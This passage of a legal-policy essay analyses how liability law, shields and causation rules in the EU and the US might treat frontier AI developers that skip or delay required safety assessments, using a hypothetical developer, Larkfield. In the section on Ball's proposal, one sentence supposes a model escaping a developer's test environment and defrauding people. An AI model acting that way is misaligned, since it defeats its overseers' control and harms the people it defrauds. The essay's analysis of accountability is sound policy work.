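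The claimant ordinarily has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them. Under Article 10, however, a court must presume a defect if the claimant shows that the product does not comply with mandatory EU or national product safety requirements meant to protect against the kind of damage the claimant suffered. The manufacturer can rebut the presumption.

#### Does a missing assessment count?

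The EU's AI Act already requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, and to assess and reduce systemic risks. It is unclear whether breaking this duty would trigger the presumption. The developer has the better argument from the wording, because Article 10 concerns a product that fails to comply, while the AI Act's evaluation duty falls on the company. The example in the directive's preamble also involves a missing feature rather than a skipped test: a product without the legally required means of recording its own operation.

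The claimant has the better argument about the presumption's purpose, which, according to the preamble, is to strengthen the link between safety rules and liability. The systemic risks in the AI Act also include dangers to public health and safety. Courts have not been able to settle the question because the directive does not yet apply to any product. A national legislature or the EU could settle it sooner by stating that an assessment duty is a product safety requirement.

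Article 10 also requires a court to presume a defect if the manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence when ordered to. This is a serious threat to a developer that hides a bad report, but it helps claimants less when the developer skipped the assessment. The duty covers only evidence at the defendant's disposal, and a developer that never ran the tests has no results to disclose.

If the presumption did apply, the first Larkfield would have to show that its model was as safe as people were entitled to expect. It could run the tests after the attack and offer the results, but by then everyone would know about the flaw. The victims would still have to connect their injuries to the model's defect, but they would not have to show that an assessment would have found it, which is difficult to prove.

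The second Larkfield would be in a much better position. A late document does not obviously make the product non-compliant, and if a court decided that it did, Larkfield could produce its assessment as evidence of safety. It might still lose if the flaw was real, but because of the flaw rather than the late document.

The directive would still not cover most of the $20bn, because only natural persons can claim and they cannot recover for property they use exclusively for professional purposes. A patient injured when a hospital loses power could sue under it, but the hospital and the power company would need some other claim.

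#### The AI LEAD Act

An American bill, the *AI LEAD Act*, goes further in some respects. Senator Richard Durbin, a Democrat, and Senator Hawley introduced it in the U.S. Senate in 2025 to create a federal product liability claim for AI systems. Under the bill, a product that violates an applicable safety statute or regulation would count as defective with respect to the risks that law was meant to reduce. This is stronger than a presumption because the developer could not rebut it. The bill also covers financial injury, including many losses that the European directive leaves out.

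The bill's drafting is less clear than its aim. Its rule on safety violations applies to claims for careless design and inadequate warnings, but does not mention the bill's strict liability claim for defective products. A product could therefore be defective by law, and the claimant could still have to show that a failure of reasonable care caused the harm. Courts would have to decide whether the violation also established a lack of reasonable care.

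Like the directive, the bill leaves unclear whether a developer's failure to test makes the *product* non-compliant. But the claimant might not need to resolve this, since the bill defines "design" to include training, testing and auditing. The first Larkfield's victims could argue directly that releasing a model without testing it was careless design.

The second Larkfield would face more legal risk under this bill than under the directive. If a court treated the publication deadline as part of a safety statute, the model would count as defective, and the assessment could not change that. Larkfield would have to argue that a deadline for a summary does not reduce physical risk, or that its two-day delay caused no harm. Both arguments are good, but a company should not have to make them over a filing error.

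The bill would let the attorney general, state attorneys general, individuals and groups of individuals sue. It does not list companies, even though its headings refer to harm to businesses. Larkfield's largest victims might therefore have to rely on state law, which the bill would override only where the two conflict.

### Strict liability for those who skip

Scherer's certification scheme made developers strictly liable if they had no certificate, and a legislature could apply the same rule to developers that skip a required assessment. None of the three state frontier laws does so, but New York has long had a comparable rule for construction. Section 240 of its Labor Law, often called the Scaffold Law, requires owners and contractors to give workers at height proper protection, such as sound ladders and scaffolds. If they don't and a worker falls as a result, they are liable even if they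 were careful in every other way, and the worker's own carelessness does not reduce the award.

The liability still depends on a violation. In *Blake v. Neighborhood Housing Services* (2003), a contractor was hurt when the upper part of his extension ladder slid down. The jury found that the ladder gave proper protection, and he may not have locked it. New York's highest court rejected his claim because an owner that provides the right equipment is not liable for every fall.

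A version for AI could follow the Scaffold Law and make a developer strictly liable only for harm that the missing assessment caused. That would add little to negligence per se, apart from removing most excuses. Alternatively, the AI version could follow Scherer and make the developer strictly liable for all harm caused by an unassessed model. This would be far tougher on the first Larkfield, because its victims would not have to prove carelessness or what the tests would have found.

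It could also be far too harsh on the second Larkfield, whose assessment has reduced the expected harm to $80m. Suppose that a careful developer owes nothing under ordinary negligence, that Larkfield could pay in full, and that the danger is spread evenly over the model's first year. If a two-day delay made Larkfield strictly liable for the whole year, the delay would cost it $80m on average. If strict liability ended when Larkfield published the summary, the average cost would be about $440,000.

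The statute should specify when strict liability ends. A temporary rule would give a late developer such as Larkfield more reason to publish its summary, because every day of delay would add to its exposure. Under a permanent rule, publishing after the deadline would gain it nothing in court.

Even the temporary rule is hard to apply if the assessment is late. Suppose Larkfield tests its model two days after release, but thieves have already copied the weights and use them in an attack six months later. A fair rule would cover that attack, because the relevant date is when the weights were stolen, not when the damage occurred.

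### Losing a cap on damages

Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act in 1990, a year after the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska. Companies responsible for a spill are strictly liable for clean-up costs and for specified damages, such as lost income and harm to natural resources. In return, the act limits how much they owe. The original limit for an offshore drilling facility was $75m in damages, plus all clean-up costs.

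A company loses the limit on its liability if the spill was caused by gross negligence, wilful misconduct or a violation of an applicable federal safety, construction or operating regulation. Violations by the company's employees, agents and contractors also count. BP waived the $75m limit after the Deepwater Horizon disaster in 2010, so the courts did not have to remove it.

An equivalent AI law might make frontier developers strictly liable but cap their damages at $1bn (an invented figure) unless they skipped a required assessment. If Larkfield did the assessment, it would face a 0.4% chance of owing $1bn, or $4m on average. If it skipped the assessment and could pay in full, it would face a 1% chance of owing $20bn, or $200m on average. Doing the assessment would therefore save it $196m in expected damages, compared with $120m under strict liability without a cap. Part of that saving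 would come at the expense of victims, who would go uncompensated for $19bn of their losses if attackers got past a careful developer's safeguards.

A cap also makes small mistakes very expensive. In the same disaster, the second Larkfield would owe $1bn if it had published its summary on time and $20bn if the two-day delay removed the cap, a difference of $19bn that no plausible view of the delay could justify.

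The Oil Pollution Act avoids most such results by requiring the violation to be a proximate cause of the spill. An oil company that files its emergency plan two days late can keep its liability limit if a pipe it had properly inspected later bursts from corrosion. An AI law with the same condition would protect the second Larkfield. It would also bring contractors into the dispute, because a developer could lose its liability limit over an outside testing firm's mistake.

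The oil statute is stricter about what a company does after a spill. A company loses its liability limit if it knows or has reason to know of the spill and fails to report it as the law requires. It can also lose the limit by refusing an official's request for reasonable cooperation. The government does not have to show that the failure to report caused the spill. This makes sense because prompt reporting can reduce the damage, and the company has a strong motive to stay quiet. An AI developer that conceals an attack on its model seems a better candidate for this treatment than one that publishes a summary late.

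### Keeping paperwork faults out

Several of these rules require that the violation caused the harm. This requirement protects developers that file late, but it also helps those that skipped the assessment. A two-day delay in publishing almost never causes an attack, so the second Larkfield is protected from liability. The first Larkfield can argue that skipping its tests didn't cause the harm because they would have missed the flaw. If a legislature drops the causation requirement so that the first Larkfield has to pay, it needs another way to protect the second.

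The simplest option is to tie the trigger to the tests instead of the documents. Civil liability would become stricter if a developer released a model before completing the required tests. A missing signature, a broken link or a late summary would lead only to a fine, which could grow with each day of delay, as the Illinois fine for ownership statements does. Developers should pay something for a late summary because outsiders need it on time, but they should not have to pay $80m or $19bn.

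A short grace period would be easier to administer, because anyone can check when a document appeared. But a developer could use it to release a system before testing it, so the grace period should cover only publishing the assessment, not doing the tests. Dated test records, kept where the developer cannot alter them, would let a court distinguish late publication from late testing.

A developer could comply with an assessment requirement by running only a few cheap tests, and harsher consequences for having no assessment make this more tempting. A legislature that imposes strict liability or removes a liability cap when an assessment is skipped therefore also has to decide how much testing is enough.

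## Shielding developers who do the assessment

A legislature can also reduce liability for developers that do the assessment and leave the law unchanged for those that skip it. Larkfield, for example, would get some protection from ordinary lawsuits only if it ran the tests. Haykel (2025), in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, calls this approach the carrot, meaning immunity in exchange for measures such as outside audits and public disclosure. Scherer's certificate was an early version, but it only reduced developers' exposure from strict liability to negligence. The newer proposals start from negligence, and most reduce liability further.

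### How much protection to give

A liability shield can take several forms:

- Full immunity defeats the claim even if the victim can prove that the developer was careless.
- A rebuttable presumption of reasonable care makes the court treat the developer as careful until the victim shows otherwise.
- A cap lets victims sue and win, but only up to a fixed amount.
- Federal pre-emption displaces claims under state law. Unless Congress creates a federal claim to replace them, victims may have nothing left to sue under.

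A presumption that a developer who did the assessment took reasonable care often adds little protection, because the claimant in a negligence case already has to prove carelessness. The presumption matters more if the statute requires unusually strong evidence to rebut it.

A shield is worth only as much to a developer as the liability it removes. Suppose Larkfield could pay in full, but victims of an untested model had a one-in-ten chance of winning. Larkfield would expect to owe $20m if it skipped the assessment. Complete immunity would save it at most that amount, so it would not spend $50m on an assessment to get it. The assessment would be worth the cost only if victims won more than one case in four. A legislature that wants to encourage testing with a shield therefore needs lawsuits against developers who skip the assessment to be a real threat.

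### Ball's private regulators

The most developed proposal is Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Ball, a policy analyst, doubted that a single government agency could keep up with AI or resist lobbying by the professions that AI threatens. The scheme works like this:

1. A legislature sets up a commission that licenses private regulators. They need technical and legal expertise and must be independent of the industry.
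2. A developer may apply to one of these regulators for certification. If it doesn't, ordinary tort law continues to apply to it.
3. The private regulator checks the developer against published safety and security standards and audits it once a year.
4. While it is certified, the developer is immune from all tort claims over harm that other people cause by misusing its models.
5. The developer loses its immunity if it acts recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence. The private regulator can also withdraw it for non-compliance.
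6. The commission periodically audits the private regulators and can revoke the licence of a negligent one. Every developer certified by that regulator then loses its immunity.

Certified developers would remain liable for what they do themselves. If a model escaped from a developer's test environment and defrauded people, the victims could sue, as could an employee who slipped on the office floor. Claims under statutes, such as civil rights and consumer protection laws, would also survive. But the attack in the Larkfield example is misuse by outsiders, so if Larkfield were certified, it would owe the victims nothing for ordinary carelessness.

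Ball's main argument is that AI is a platform technology, like electricity or the telephone. A power company may be liable if its badly maintained line starts a fire, but not if a customer uses its electricity to commit a crime. Negligence depends on foreseeability, and Ball argues that because people use intelligence for everything, it is hard to say which misuses of an AI model would not be foreseeable. Juries with no expertise would set the industry's first safety standards through their verdicts in individual, unusual cases.

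The comparison with power companies is only partly convincing. A power company can't make its electricity unusable for fraud, but an AI developer can train a model to refuse to help with it, test whether the refusals hold and watch for suspicious customers. Ball accepted that developers should bear some of the cost of misuse and pointed out that many platform industries are heavily regulated in return for their legal protection. So the disagreement is about whether an annual audit by a private body is enough regulation to replace the lawsuits.

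Certification might not catch a skipped assessment. Ball would certify the company rather than each model, because developers update their models almost weekly. Suppose a developer passes its audit in January and releases an untested model in March. It stays certified until somebody notices. People harmed by the model could argue that releasing it untested was grossly negligent, but then a court would have to decide how careless the developer had been, and certification was supposed to avoid that kind of dispute.

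Ball also offered weaker forms of protection. The immunity could stop at, say, $500m of property damage, with either a presumption of reasonable care or no protection above that. Or certified developers could get only a presumption of reasonable care for every claim, though Ball expected that some would then decline to join.

### California's SB 813

Ball was a fellow at Fathom, which sponsored a similar California bill, State Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813. The bill initially went further than Ball's proposal. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes the March 2025 version, under which a private body chosen by the attorney general would certify AI models and applications. A product's certification at the time of the harm would be a complete defence to claims for personal injury or property damage, except for intentional misconduct.

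In an example from the committee's analysis, a company buys certified software for its self-driving cars, notices serious safety problems and puts the cars on the road anyway, and one of them kills a pedestrian. The pedestrian's family can sue neither the company nor the developer. The shield is meant to reward developers for testing, but the analysis pointed out that it would also give companies using certified software a reason not to look for dangers, because knowing about them might make their misconduct seem intentional.

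Fathom hoped to become one of the certifiers. The Consumer Attorneys of California opposed the bill, and so did the California Chamber of Commerce and the trade group TechNet, whose members stood to gain from the immunity. The Chamber and TechNet both objected to the industry's exclusion from the certifying bodies, and the Chamber also objected to vague terms such as "heightened care".

In April 2025 McNerney agreed to replace the defence with a rebuttable presumption of due care, for developers only. A claimant could overcome the presumption with any admissible evidence that the court found contrary to it, and a claimant in a negligence case would need such evidence anyway. The version before the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection in *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) dealt with standards for AI auditors and no longer had any shield among its listed provisions. AI safety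 groups now supported the bill, and technology trade associations still opposed it.

SB 813 became law on September 9, 2026, after votes of 67–6 in the Assembly and 39–0 in the Senate, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813*. It gives a state agency until January 1, 2028 to take steps towards selecting and regulating "independent verification organizations". The law keeps these independent assessors but drops the legal protection for developers who use them; the official summary, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), mentions neither immunity nor a presumption.

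### The RISE Act

Republican US Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act in June 2025. It covers a narrower situation, in which a professional such as a doctor or lawyer uses an AI product while serving a client. If the product's error harmed the client, the developer would be immune from civil liability, but the client could still sue the professional for malpractice.

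To qualify for immunity, the developer must publish a model card, which describes how it trained and evaluated the model, and the specification that governs the model's behaviour. It must also tell professionals about known failures and limitations, and keep the documents up to date, adding any newly discovered failure within 30 days. A developer that engages in reckless or wilful misconduct loses the immunity.

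The bill rewards disclosure more than testing. A developer could qualify for protection by frankly describing a limited evaluation. That is defensible when a trained professional reads the document and decides whether to rely on the model. But the disclosure would not help strangers whose computers an attacker damages, and the bill would not shield Larkfield from their claims. The AI Futures Project, a research nonprofit, tentatively supported the bill but noted that a company could keep its specification secret by accepting liability instead. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027.

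### Illinois and the largest disasters

In February 2026 State Senator Bill Cunningham introduced SB 3444, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026). The bill would have protected developers from liability for "critical harms", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or at least $1bn in property damage. The harm had to involve a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it. Illinois later enacted a law with a similar name that does not include this protection.

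Under SB 3444, a developer that published a safety protocol, followed it before release and published a report summarising its assessments would be liable for the largest harms only if it had caused them intentionally or recklessly. Ball's $500m variant would do the reverse, protecting developers from smaller claims and exposing them to the largest. A careless developer that met SB 3444's conditions could owe $900m for an accident that caused $900m of damage and nothing for one that caused $1.1bn.

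A developer that skipped the tests in its own protocol would ordinarily lose the protection, but the bill offered two alternatives. A developer that had produced a suitable protocol would also count as compliant if it agreed to be bound by the European Union's safety requirements for general-purpose models, or if it signed an agreement giving a US agency access to its models for evaluation. Read literally, neither alternative required anyone to have tested the model before release.

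*Illinois Senate subcommittee holds hearing on legislation to regulate AI* (Cutinello, 2026) described the bill as an OpenAI initiative. The company argued that the approach would reduce serious risks while still letting people and businesses use the technology. Its rival Anthropic opposed the bill. *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) also quoted two law professors who criticised it. Anat Lior expected intent to be very hard to prove, and Weil objected that developers would get near-total protection in return for very little. According to *It's just a bill* (Capitol Fax, 2026), the Secure AI Project, an advocacy group, told WIRED that 90% of Illinoisans it polled opposed exempting AI companies from liability. The poll question did not mention that companies would take on safety duties in return, so the result is weak evidence of what people thought of that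 exchange.

OpenAI withdrew its support for the bill in written testimony on May 12 and endorsed mandatory outside audits instead, X-Risk Daily reported in *OpenAI reverses course, backs mandatory third-party AI safety audits in Illinois* (2026). Ten days later the state Senate sent the bill back to its Assignments Committee, which is the last action listed in the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026).

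### Anti-terrorism technology

Congress has made a similar bargain before. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, companies worried that lawsuits would ruin them if they sold a bomb detector that missed a bomb. The SAFETY Act of 2002 lets them apply to the Department of Homeland Security for protection, which comes at two levels.

At the lower level, called designation, the company's liability for a terrorist attack is capped at the amount of insurance the department requires it to carry. Victims can't get punitive damages, but an insurer backs the sum they can claim. At the higher level, called certification, the department reviews the product's design. If it decides that the product is safe and will work as intended, the company is presumed to have a complete defence. A claimant can overcome this presumption only by showing fraud or wilful misconduct in the company's submissions to the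 department. This presumption is far stronger than the one in the amended SB 813.

A liability shield can also lead to lawsuits. After a gunman killed dozens of people at a Las Vegas festival in 2017, MGM Resorts, which owned the hotel he fired from, sued more than 1,000 victims. It asked courts to rule that the SAFETY Act protected it because it had hired a certified security firm. The Department of Homeland Security had not declared the shooting an act of terrorism, as the act requires. MGM eventually settled for up to $800m, so no court decided whether the shield applied.

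### How closely the government looked

Two Supreme Court cases about medical devices show that protection from liability can depend heavily on how closely the government reviewed the device. Federal law bars states from imposing device requirements that are "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones, and manufacturers argued that this ruled out state injury claims.

In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court let Lora Lohr sue the manufacturer of her pacemaker, which had failed and left her needing emergency surgery. The Food and Drug Administration had allowed the pacemaker's sale because it was substantially equivalent to a device already on the market. Such reviews took an average of 20 hours, and the agency had not decided that either device was safe.

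*Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) concerned a catheter that burst in Charles Riegel's artery during surgery. The device had gone through premarket approval, in which the FDA spends an average of about 1,200 hours weighing a product's risks against its benefits. After approval, the manufacturer may not change the design in ways that affect safety without the agency's permission. The Supreme Court held 8–1 that federal law pre-empted Riegel's claims. A jury that demanded a safer catheter would have been overruling the FDA's decision about the device's risks and benefits.

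Patients can still sue over an approved device if the manufacturer broke the federal requirements and state law imposes the same duty. A federal AI law could similarly pre-empt claims against developers that passed a demanding review and leave those that skipped it open to lawsuits. None of the AI shields above required a public agency to review the model in nearly this much depth. SB 3444 would have given developers roughly the protection that Medtronic had in *Riegel*, with less scrutiny than the pacemaker in *Lohr* received.

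Congress has considered broader pre-emption. A House draft released in June 2026 would have barred states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would impose a duty of care, let the federal government block unsafe models and override state AI laws, as Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

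Overriding state AI laws would not necessarily stop injury claims. Ordinary negligence law does not target AI, so a claim based on it might survive the House draft's wording, but a claim that took its standard from a state AI statute would be at greater risk. The next Congress may also take a different approach. Democrats, who won both chambers in November, are preparing bills on independent testing and company liability, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026).

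### The remaining $80m

Under full immunity, Larkfield pays for none of the $80m of expected harm that remains after its assessment, so it loses its financial reason to reduce the risk further.

Suppose Larkfield could spend another $10m on monitoring its customers, which would cut the remaining chance of an attack from 0.4% to 0.2% and prevent $40m of expected harm. If Larkfield were strictly liable and could pay damages in full, it would buy the monitoring. It probably would under negligence too, since a court could find it careless not to. If it were immune, the monitoring would save it nothing. The complaint about box-ticking is strongest here, because even an excellent assessment leaves useful precautions untaken, and the shield removes the developer's reason to take them.

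The certifier could require the monitoring, but it would then have to think of every worthwhile precaution for every model before the developer does. Ball hoped that competing private regulators, using AI themselves, would be inventive enough to do this. But developers choose and may pay their certifier, so regulators can also compete by requiring less. Ball's answer was to punish a lax regulator's clients collectively, so that a developer could lose its immunity because of another client's disaster. This threat would deter developers if they believed it, but they may not, because the commission would have to strip several large companies of immunity at once, including some that had done nothing wrong.

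The proposal's effect on compensation is harder to defend. Ball observed that only about half of the money awarded in tort cases reaches the victims, compared with about 85% under the federal vaccine injury programme. This is a good argument for replacing lawsuits with a compensation fund, but Ball's proposal doesn't include one. Victims of misuse would therefore get nothing from a certified developer unless they could show something worse than ordinary carelessness.

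The best argument for a shield is certainty. In theory a careful developer owes nothing under negligence, but courts make mistakes. If victims of a $20bn attack had a one-in-four chance of wrongly persuading a jury that a careful Larkfield was careless, Larkfield's expected liability would be $20m. That risk might also lead it to delay a useful model or avoid keeping frank records. Immunity would remove the risk, and Haykel notes that in principle it also encourages companies to be open about their practices. How much the public learns depends on the conditions attached to immunity, though, and SB 3444 let developers redact the summaries it asked for.

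Certainty should also persuade developers to volunteer, but its appeal seems limited, since business groups opposed SB 813 even when the bill offered almost complete immunity.

The Consumer Attorneys of California argued that developers don't need immunity to benefit from a good certificate. A developer can already show the court that it met a demanding independent standard, and the court can treat that as evidence of reasonable care. Immunity would protect some careful developers from mistaken juries, but it would also protect careless ones whose certifier had missed something. A presumption that strong evidence can overcome, or a liability cap backed by insurance, gives developers less certainty than immunity but still gives victims of a bad certificate some way to recover damages.

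## Proving that the missing assessment caused the harm

A liability shield appeals only to developers that expect to lose in court without one, and a developer that skipped its assessment may well win. To win a negligence claim, its victims must prove both that the model hurt them and that the careless part of the developer's conduct caused the harm. Ramakrishnan notes that scholars call this second requirement "tortious-aspect causation". Larkfield's carelessness was a failure to run tests, so the victims have to show what those tests would have found and what Larkfield would have done about it.

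Causation is harder to prove for a skipped assessment than for most breaches, because an assessment produces only information, and somebody has to act on it to prevent harm. If a driver runs a red light and hits a pedestrian, stopping would have prevented the crash. Negligence per se does not remove the difficulty of proving causation.

### Forty per cent is not enough

The tests had an 80% chance of finding the flaw, and Larkfield then had a 75% chance of fixing it, so the chance of both was 60% (0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6). A civil claimant has to show that a claim is more likely than not to be true, meaning a probability above 50%. At 60%, the victims can recover the full $20bn, even though there is a 40% chance that the attack would have happened anyway.

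Now suppose this kind of flaw is harder to repair, and fixes that look sound work only half the time. The combined chance falls to 40%. The assessment is still worth doing, because it would cost $50m and cut the expected harm by $80m, from $200m to $120m. But every victim's claim now fails, because the attack would probably have happened even with the assessment. Larkfield expects to owe nothing whether it tests or not, so negligence law gives it no reason to spend the $50m.

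On these figures, an assessment is worth its cost if it has more than a 25% chance of preventing the attack. If the chance is between 25% and 50%, Larkfield should do the assessment but would never have to pay for skipping it. All the claims succeed or fail together because a single flaw injures everybody. If the harm came from many small, unrelated accidents, some victims would have better evidence than others, and a careless developer would lose some of the cases.

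In a real case nobody would know the percentages. Experts could estimate the chance of finding the flaw by running the missing tests on a saved copy of the model, preferably with testers who had never heard of the attack. Establishing what Larkfield would have done with the results is harder, because the best witnesses are its own managers, who might testify that they would have released the model anyway. If courts accepted that as a defence, a reckless company would be harder to sue than a responsible one. Courts would do better to ask what a careful developer would have done with the same results.

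### Why strict liability avoids the question

If Larkfield is strictly liable for harm that its model causes, nobody has to work out what the tests would have found. The victims only have to connect the model to the attack. In the 40% case, Larkfield would expect to owe $200m if it skipped the assessment and $120m if it carried it out, so a $50m assessment would reduce its expected liability by $80m.

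Weil argues for strict liability on the ground that tortious-aspect causation, meaning that the wrongful part of the defendant's conduct caused the harm, is hard to prove. AI models are so opaque, Weil says, that a claimant may be unable to connect a harmful malfunction to a lack of testing.

Ramakrishnan replies that courts often relax the ordinary rules of proof when those rules would defeat a whole class of deserving claimants. Someone hurt by a product that carried no warning can rarely prove that they would have obeyed one, so some courts presume that they would have. Presuming that a developer would have acted on a bad test result extends that reasoning only slightly. Judge Guido Calabresi went further in *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), reasoning that if an act is careless because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident then happens, a jury may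 conclude that the carelessness caused it. Judges also tend to be more lenient about causation when the evidence of carelessness is strong.

So victims have a better chance of winning a negligence claim than the arithmetic suggests. But a judge's leniency mostly helps them get their case to a jury, and a developer with good evidence that the tests would have missed the danger could still win there. Larkfield's managers also have to decide about the $50m years before they know how lenient a judge will be.

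Developers can still dispute causation under strict liability. OpenAI has answered one lawsuit over a user's suicide partly by alleging that the user had a pre-existing mental illness. When it is unclear whether a model caused a death, Ramakrishnan expects judges to consider how careless the developer was, even if the official rule is strict liability.

### The unlicensed chiropractor

The law forbade Larkfield to release the model before assessing it, so the victims might simply argue that the attackers would have had no model to misuse if Larkfield had obeyed.

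In *Brown v. Shyne* (1926), the New York Court of Appeals accepted that a patient would have escaped injury if her unlicensed chiropractor had obeyed the law and not practised. But the licensing law existed to protect patients from unskilled treatment, so his breach mattered only if unskilled treatment had injured her. By the same reasoning, Larkfield's victims have to show that the tests would have protected them, not just that the release was unlawful.

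Judge Crane dissented. In his view, someone whose illegal medical practice directly injures a patient should pay, however skilful the treatment was.

New York's legislature later moved closer to his position. The New York State Senate's *Physician, dentist, podiatrist, chiropractor and nurse* (2014) treats practising medicine without authorisation as prima facie evidence of negligence if the treatment caused the injury. The patient must still prove that the treatment caused the injury, but not that the missing licence did. A similar statute for AI would require victims to prove that the model caused their losses, and would then presume that releasing it was careless. Victims would not have to prove what the skipped tests would have found, provided that courts treated the release itself as the careless act.

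### Making the defendant prove it

Maritime law has a much harsher rule. In June 1869 a sailing ship, the *Mary Troop*, was moving slowly through dense fog about 200 miles from Sandy Hook, at the approach to New York. The law required a moving sailing ship to blow a foghorn, but the crew rang a bell, the signal for a ship not under way. The steamer *Pennsylvania* came through the fog at seven knots and cut the ship in two, and six people drowned.

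The sailing ship's owners sued and produced evidence that a bell carries further than a foghorn. In *The Pennsylvania* (1873), the U.S. Supreme Court refused to compare the two, because Congress had already chosen the foghorn. It held that a ship that breaks a rule intended to prevent collisions must show that its breach "could not have been" a cause, not just that it probably wasn't. The owners couldn't meet that standard. The steamer was also at fault for its speed, so the two sides shared the damages equally. Courts still apply the rule, and Syfert quotes a 2015 federal decision from Kentucky that did so.

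If the same rule applied to AI, Larkfield would have to prove that the required tests could not have led it to prevent the attack. It would lose whether they had a 40% chance of doing so or a 5% chance. It also could not argue that some informal checks of its own were just as good. The consequences would be heavier too, because Larkfield could owe the whole $20bn, while the owners of the *Mary Troop* still recovered half their damages.

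The California Supreme Court took a more moderate approach in *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970). Morris Haft and his five-year-old son drowned in a motel pool in Palm Springs. State law required the motel either to provide a lifeguard or to post a sign saying there was none, and it had done neither. Nobody saw the drownings, and a jury found for the motel. The court ordered a new trial, at which the motel would have to prove that the lack of a lifeguard had not caused the deaths. A lifeguard would have been a witness as well as a rescuer, so the motel's breach had helped create the gap in the evidence.

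The motel had also argued that a sign would have satisfied the law but made no difference, because the Hafts could see that there was no lifeguard. The court still held the motel responsible for failing to provide one. This is a good answer to managers who say they would have ignored a bad report. If the law requires a developer either to fix a dangerous flaw or to withhold the model, a developer that did neither should not be able to defend itself by choosing the most favorable account of what it would have done.

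A missing assessment is quite like a missing lifeguard, because either would have provided evidence as well as protection. But Haft's family first had to produce facts strongly suggesting that a competent lifeguard would have saved the two swimmers. The Advocate's *The case of the missing evidence* places the ruling within a narrow exception for breaches that make causation practically impossible to prove. That exception may fit skipped AI assessments less well, because experts can test a saved copy of a model after the harm, while a drowning can't be restaged.

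If Larkfield has deleted the version it released, the argument for shifting the burden of proof becomes much stronger. Plaintiff's *My dog ate your evidence* discusses *Galanek*, in which a lawyer failed to preserve a car that his client needed as evidence. The court made the lawyer prove that losing the car had not damaged the client's case.

Even if the burden of proof shifted to Larkfield, it could still win the 40% case by proving that the attack would probably have happened anyway. The burden decides the case only when the evidence is too poor to show which outcome was more likely. To make Larkfield pay when the probability is known to be 40%, a court would need either the much higher standard from *The Pennsylvania* or a different way of calculating damages.

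### Paying for a lost chance

Suppose a doctor carelessly misses a cancer, and the patient's chance of survival falls from 40% to zero. The patient would probably have died anyway, so under the ordinary rule the family recovers nothing. Some American courts instead treat the lost chance as an injury in itself and award 40% of the damages for the death. They have mostly confined this approach to medical cases.

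It would require Larkfield to pay $8bn in damages after an attack in the 40% case. Since the chance of an attack is 1%, Larkfield's expected liability for skipping the assessment would be $80m, which equals the expected harm that the assessment would have removed.

The table shows how much doing the assessment would reduce Larkfield's expected liability, assuming that Larkfield could pay in full and that after a careful assessment it would owe nothing except under strict liability.

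| Rule | Assessment has a 60% chance of preventing the attack | Assessment has a 40% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Victims must prove but-for causation | $200m | $0 |
| Larkfield must prove that the attack would probably have happened anyway | $200m | $0 if it can prove this, $200m if it cannot |
| Larkfield must prove that the assessment could not have helped | $200m | $200m |
| Larkfield pays for the lost chance | $120m | $80m |
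| Larkfield is strictly liable | $120m | $80m |

Lost-chance damages and strict liability give Larkfield the same incentive to test, which is the right one on these figures, but they compensate victims very differently. In the 40% case, strict liability would give victims the full $20bn whether or not Larkfield had tested. Lost-chance damages would give them $8bn if it hadn't tested and nothing if it had.

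The percentage is hard to find. Doctors have survival statistics from thousands of patients, but no such record exists for a newly discovered flaw in a new model. Courts have occasionally ignored the percentage. In *Gardner v. National Bulk Carriers* (1962), a captain made no attempt to rescue a sailor who had fallen overboard and had last been seen more than five hours earlier. The appeal court awarded full damages, even though the chance of finding him alive may have been small.

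### Europe's abandoned presumption

The European Commission proposed a presumption specifically for AI in September 2022. Under Article 4 of its draft AI Liability Directive, a court would presume that a defendant's fault had led to an AI system's output if the claimant met three conditions:

- The defendant had breached a duty directly intended to protect against the damage that occurred.
- It was reasonably likely that the breach had influenced the output.
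- The output had given rise to the damage.

The defendant could rebut the presumption, in particular by showing that its fault could not have caused the damage.

The presumption's details made it less helpful for a skipped assessment than it looks, even though "reasonably likely" seems an easier standard than "more likely than not". For systems that the AI Act classes as high-risk, mostly because of how they are used, only listed breaches by the developer would count. These included poor training data and inadequate cybersecurity but not a failure to assess risks. For other systems, which would probably include a general-purpose model like Larkfield's, the presumption would apply only if the court found causation "excessively difficult" to prove.

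The Council of the European Union (2024) circulated an updated draft that clarified two other limits. A failure to file documents would not trigger the presumption, so a developer that finished its tests but published the summary late would not face it. The directive would also not cover damage from a human decision if the AI system had only supplied information or advice. An attack by someone following instructions from Larkfield's model would therefore probably fall outside the directive, while an attack that the model carried out itself might not. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) criticised this gap but suggested that courts could have narrowed it by asking how far the AI system's advice had shaped the human decision.

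Euronews (2025) reported that the Commission announced in February 2025 that it planned to withdraw the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement". US Vice President JD Vance had just criticised European AI regulation at a summit in Paris, but Verfassungsblog judged that the proposal was already in trouble. The American Chamber of Commerce to the EU had called for its withdrawal in January, according to Mondaq's *Withdrawal of the AI Liability Directive*. The European Parliament's *AI liability directive* records that a study for the legal affairs committee had recommended extending the directive to general-purpose AI, but the internal market committee called it premature and unnecessary. The withdrawal became official on October 6, 2025, when the EU's Official Journal published the Council of the European Union's *Withdrawal of Commission proposals* (2025). Claimants who have to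 prove fault now depend on each country's own rules about causation, although the new Product Liability Directive will help some of them in another way.

### When a criminal uses the model

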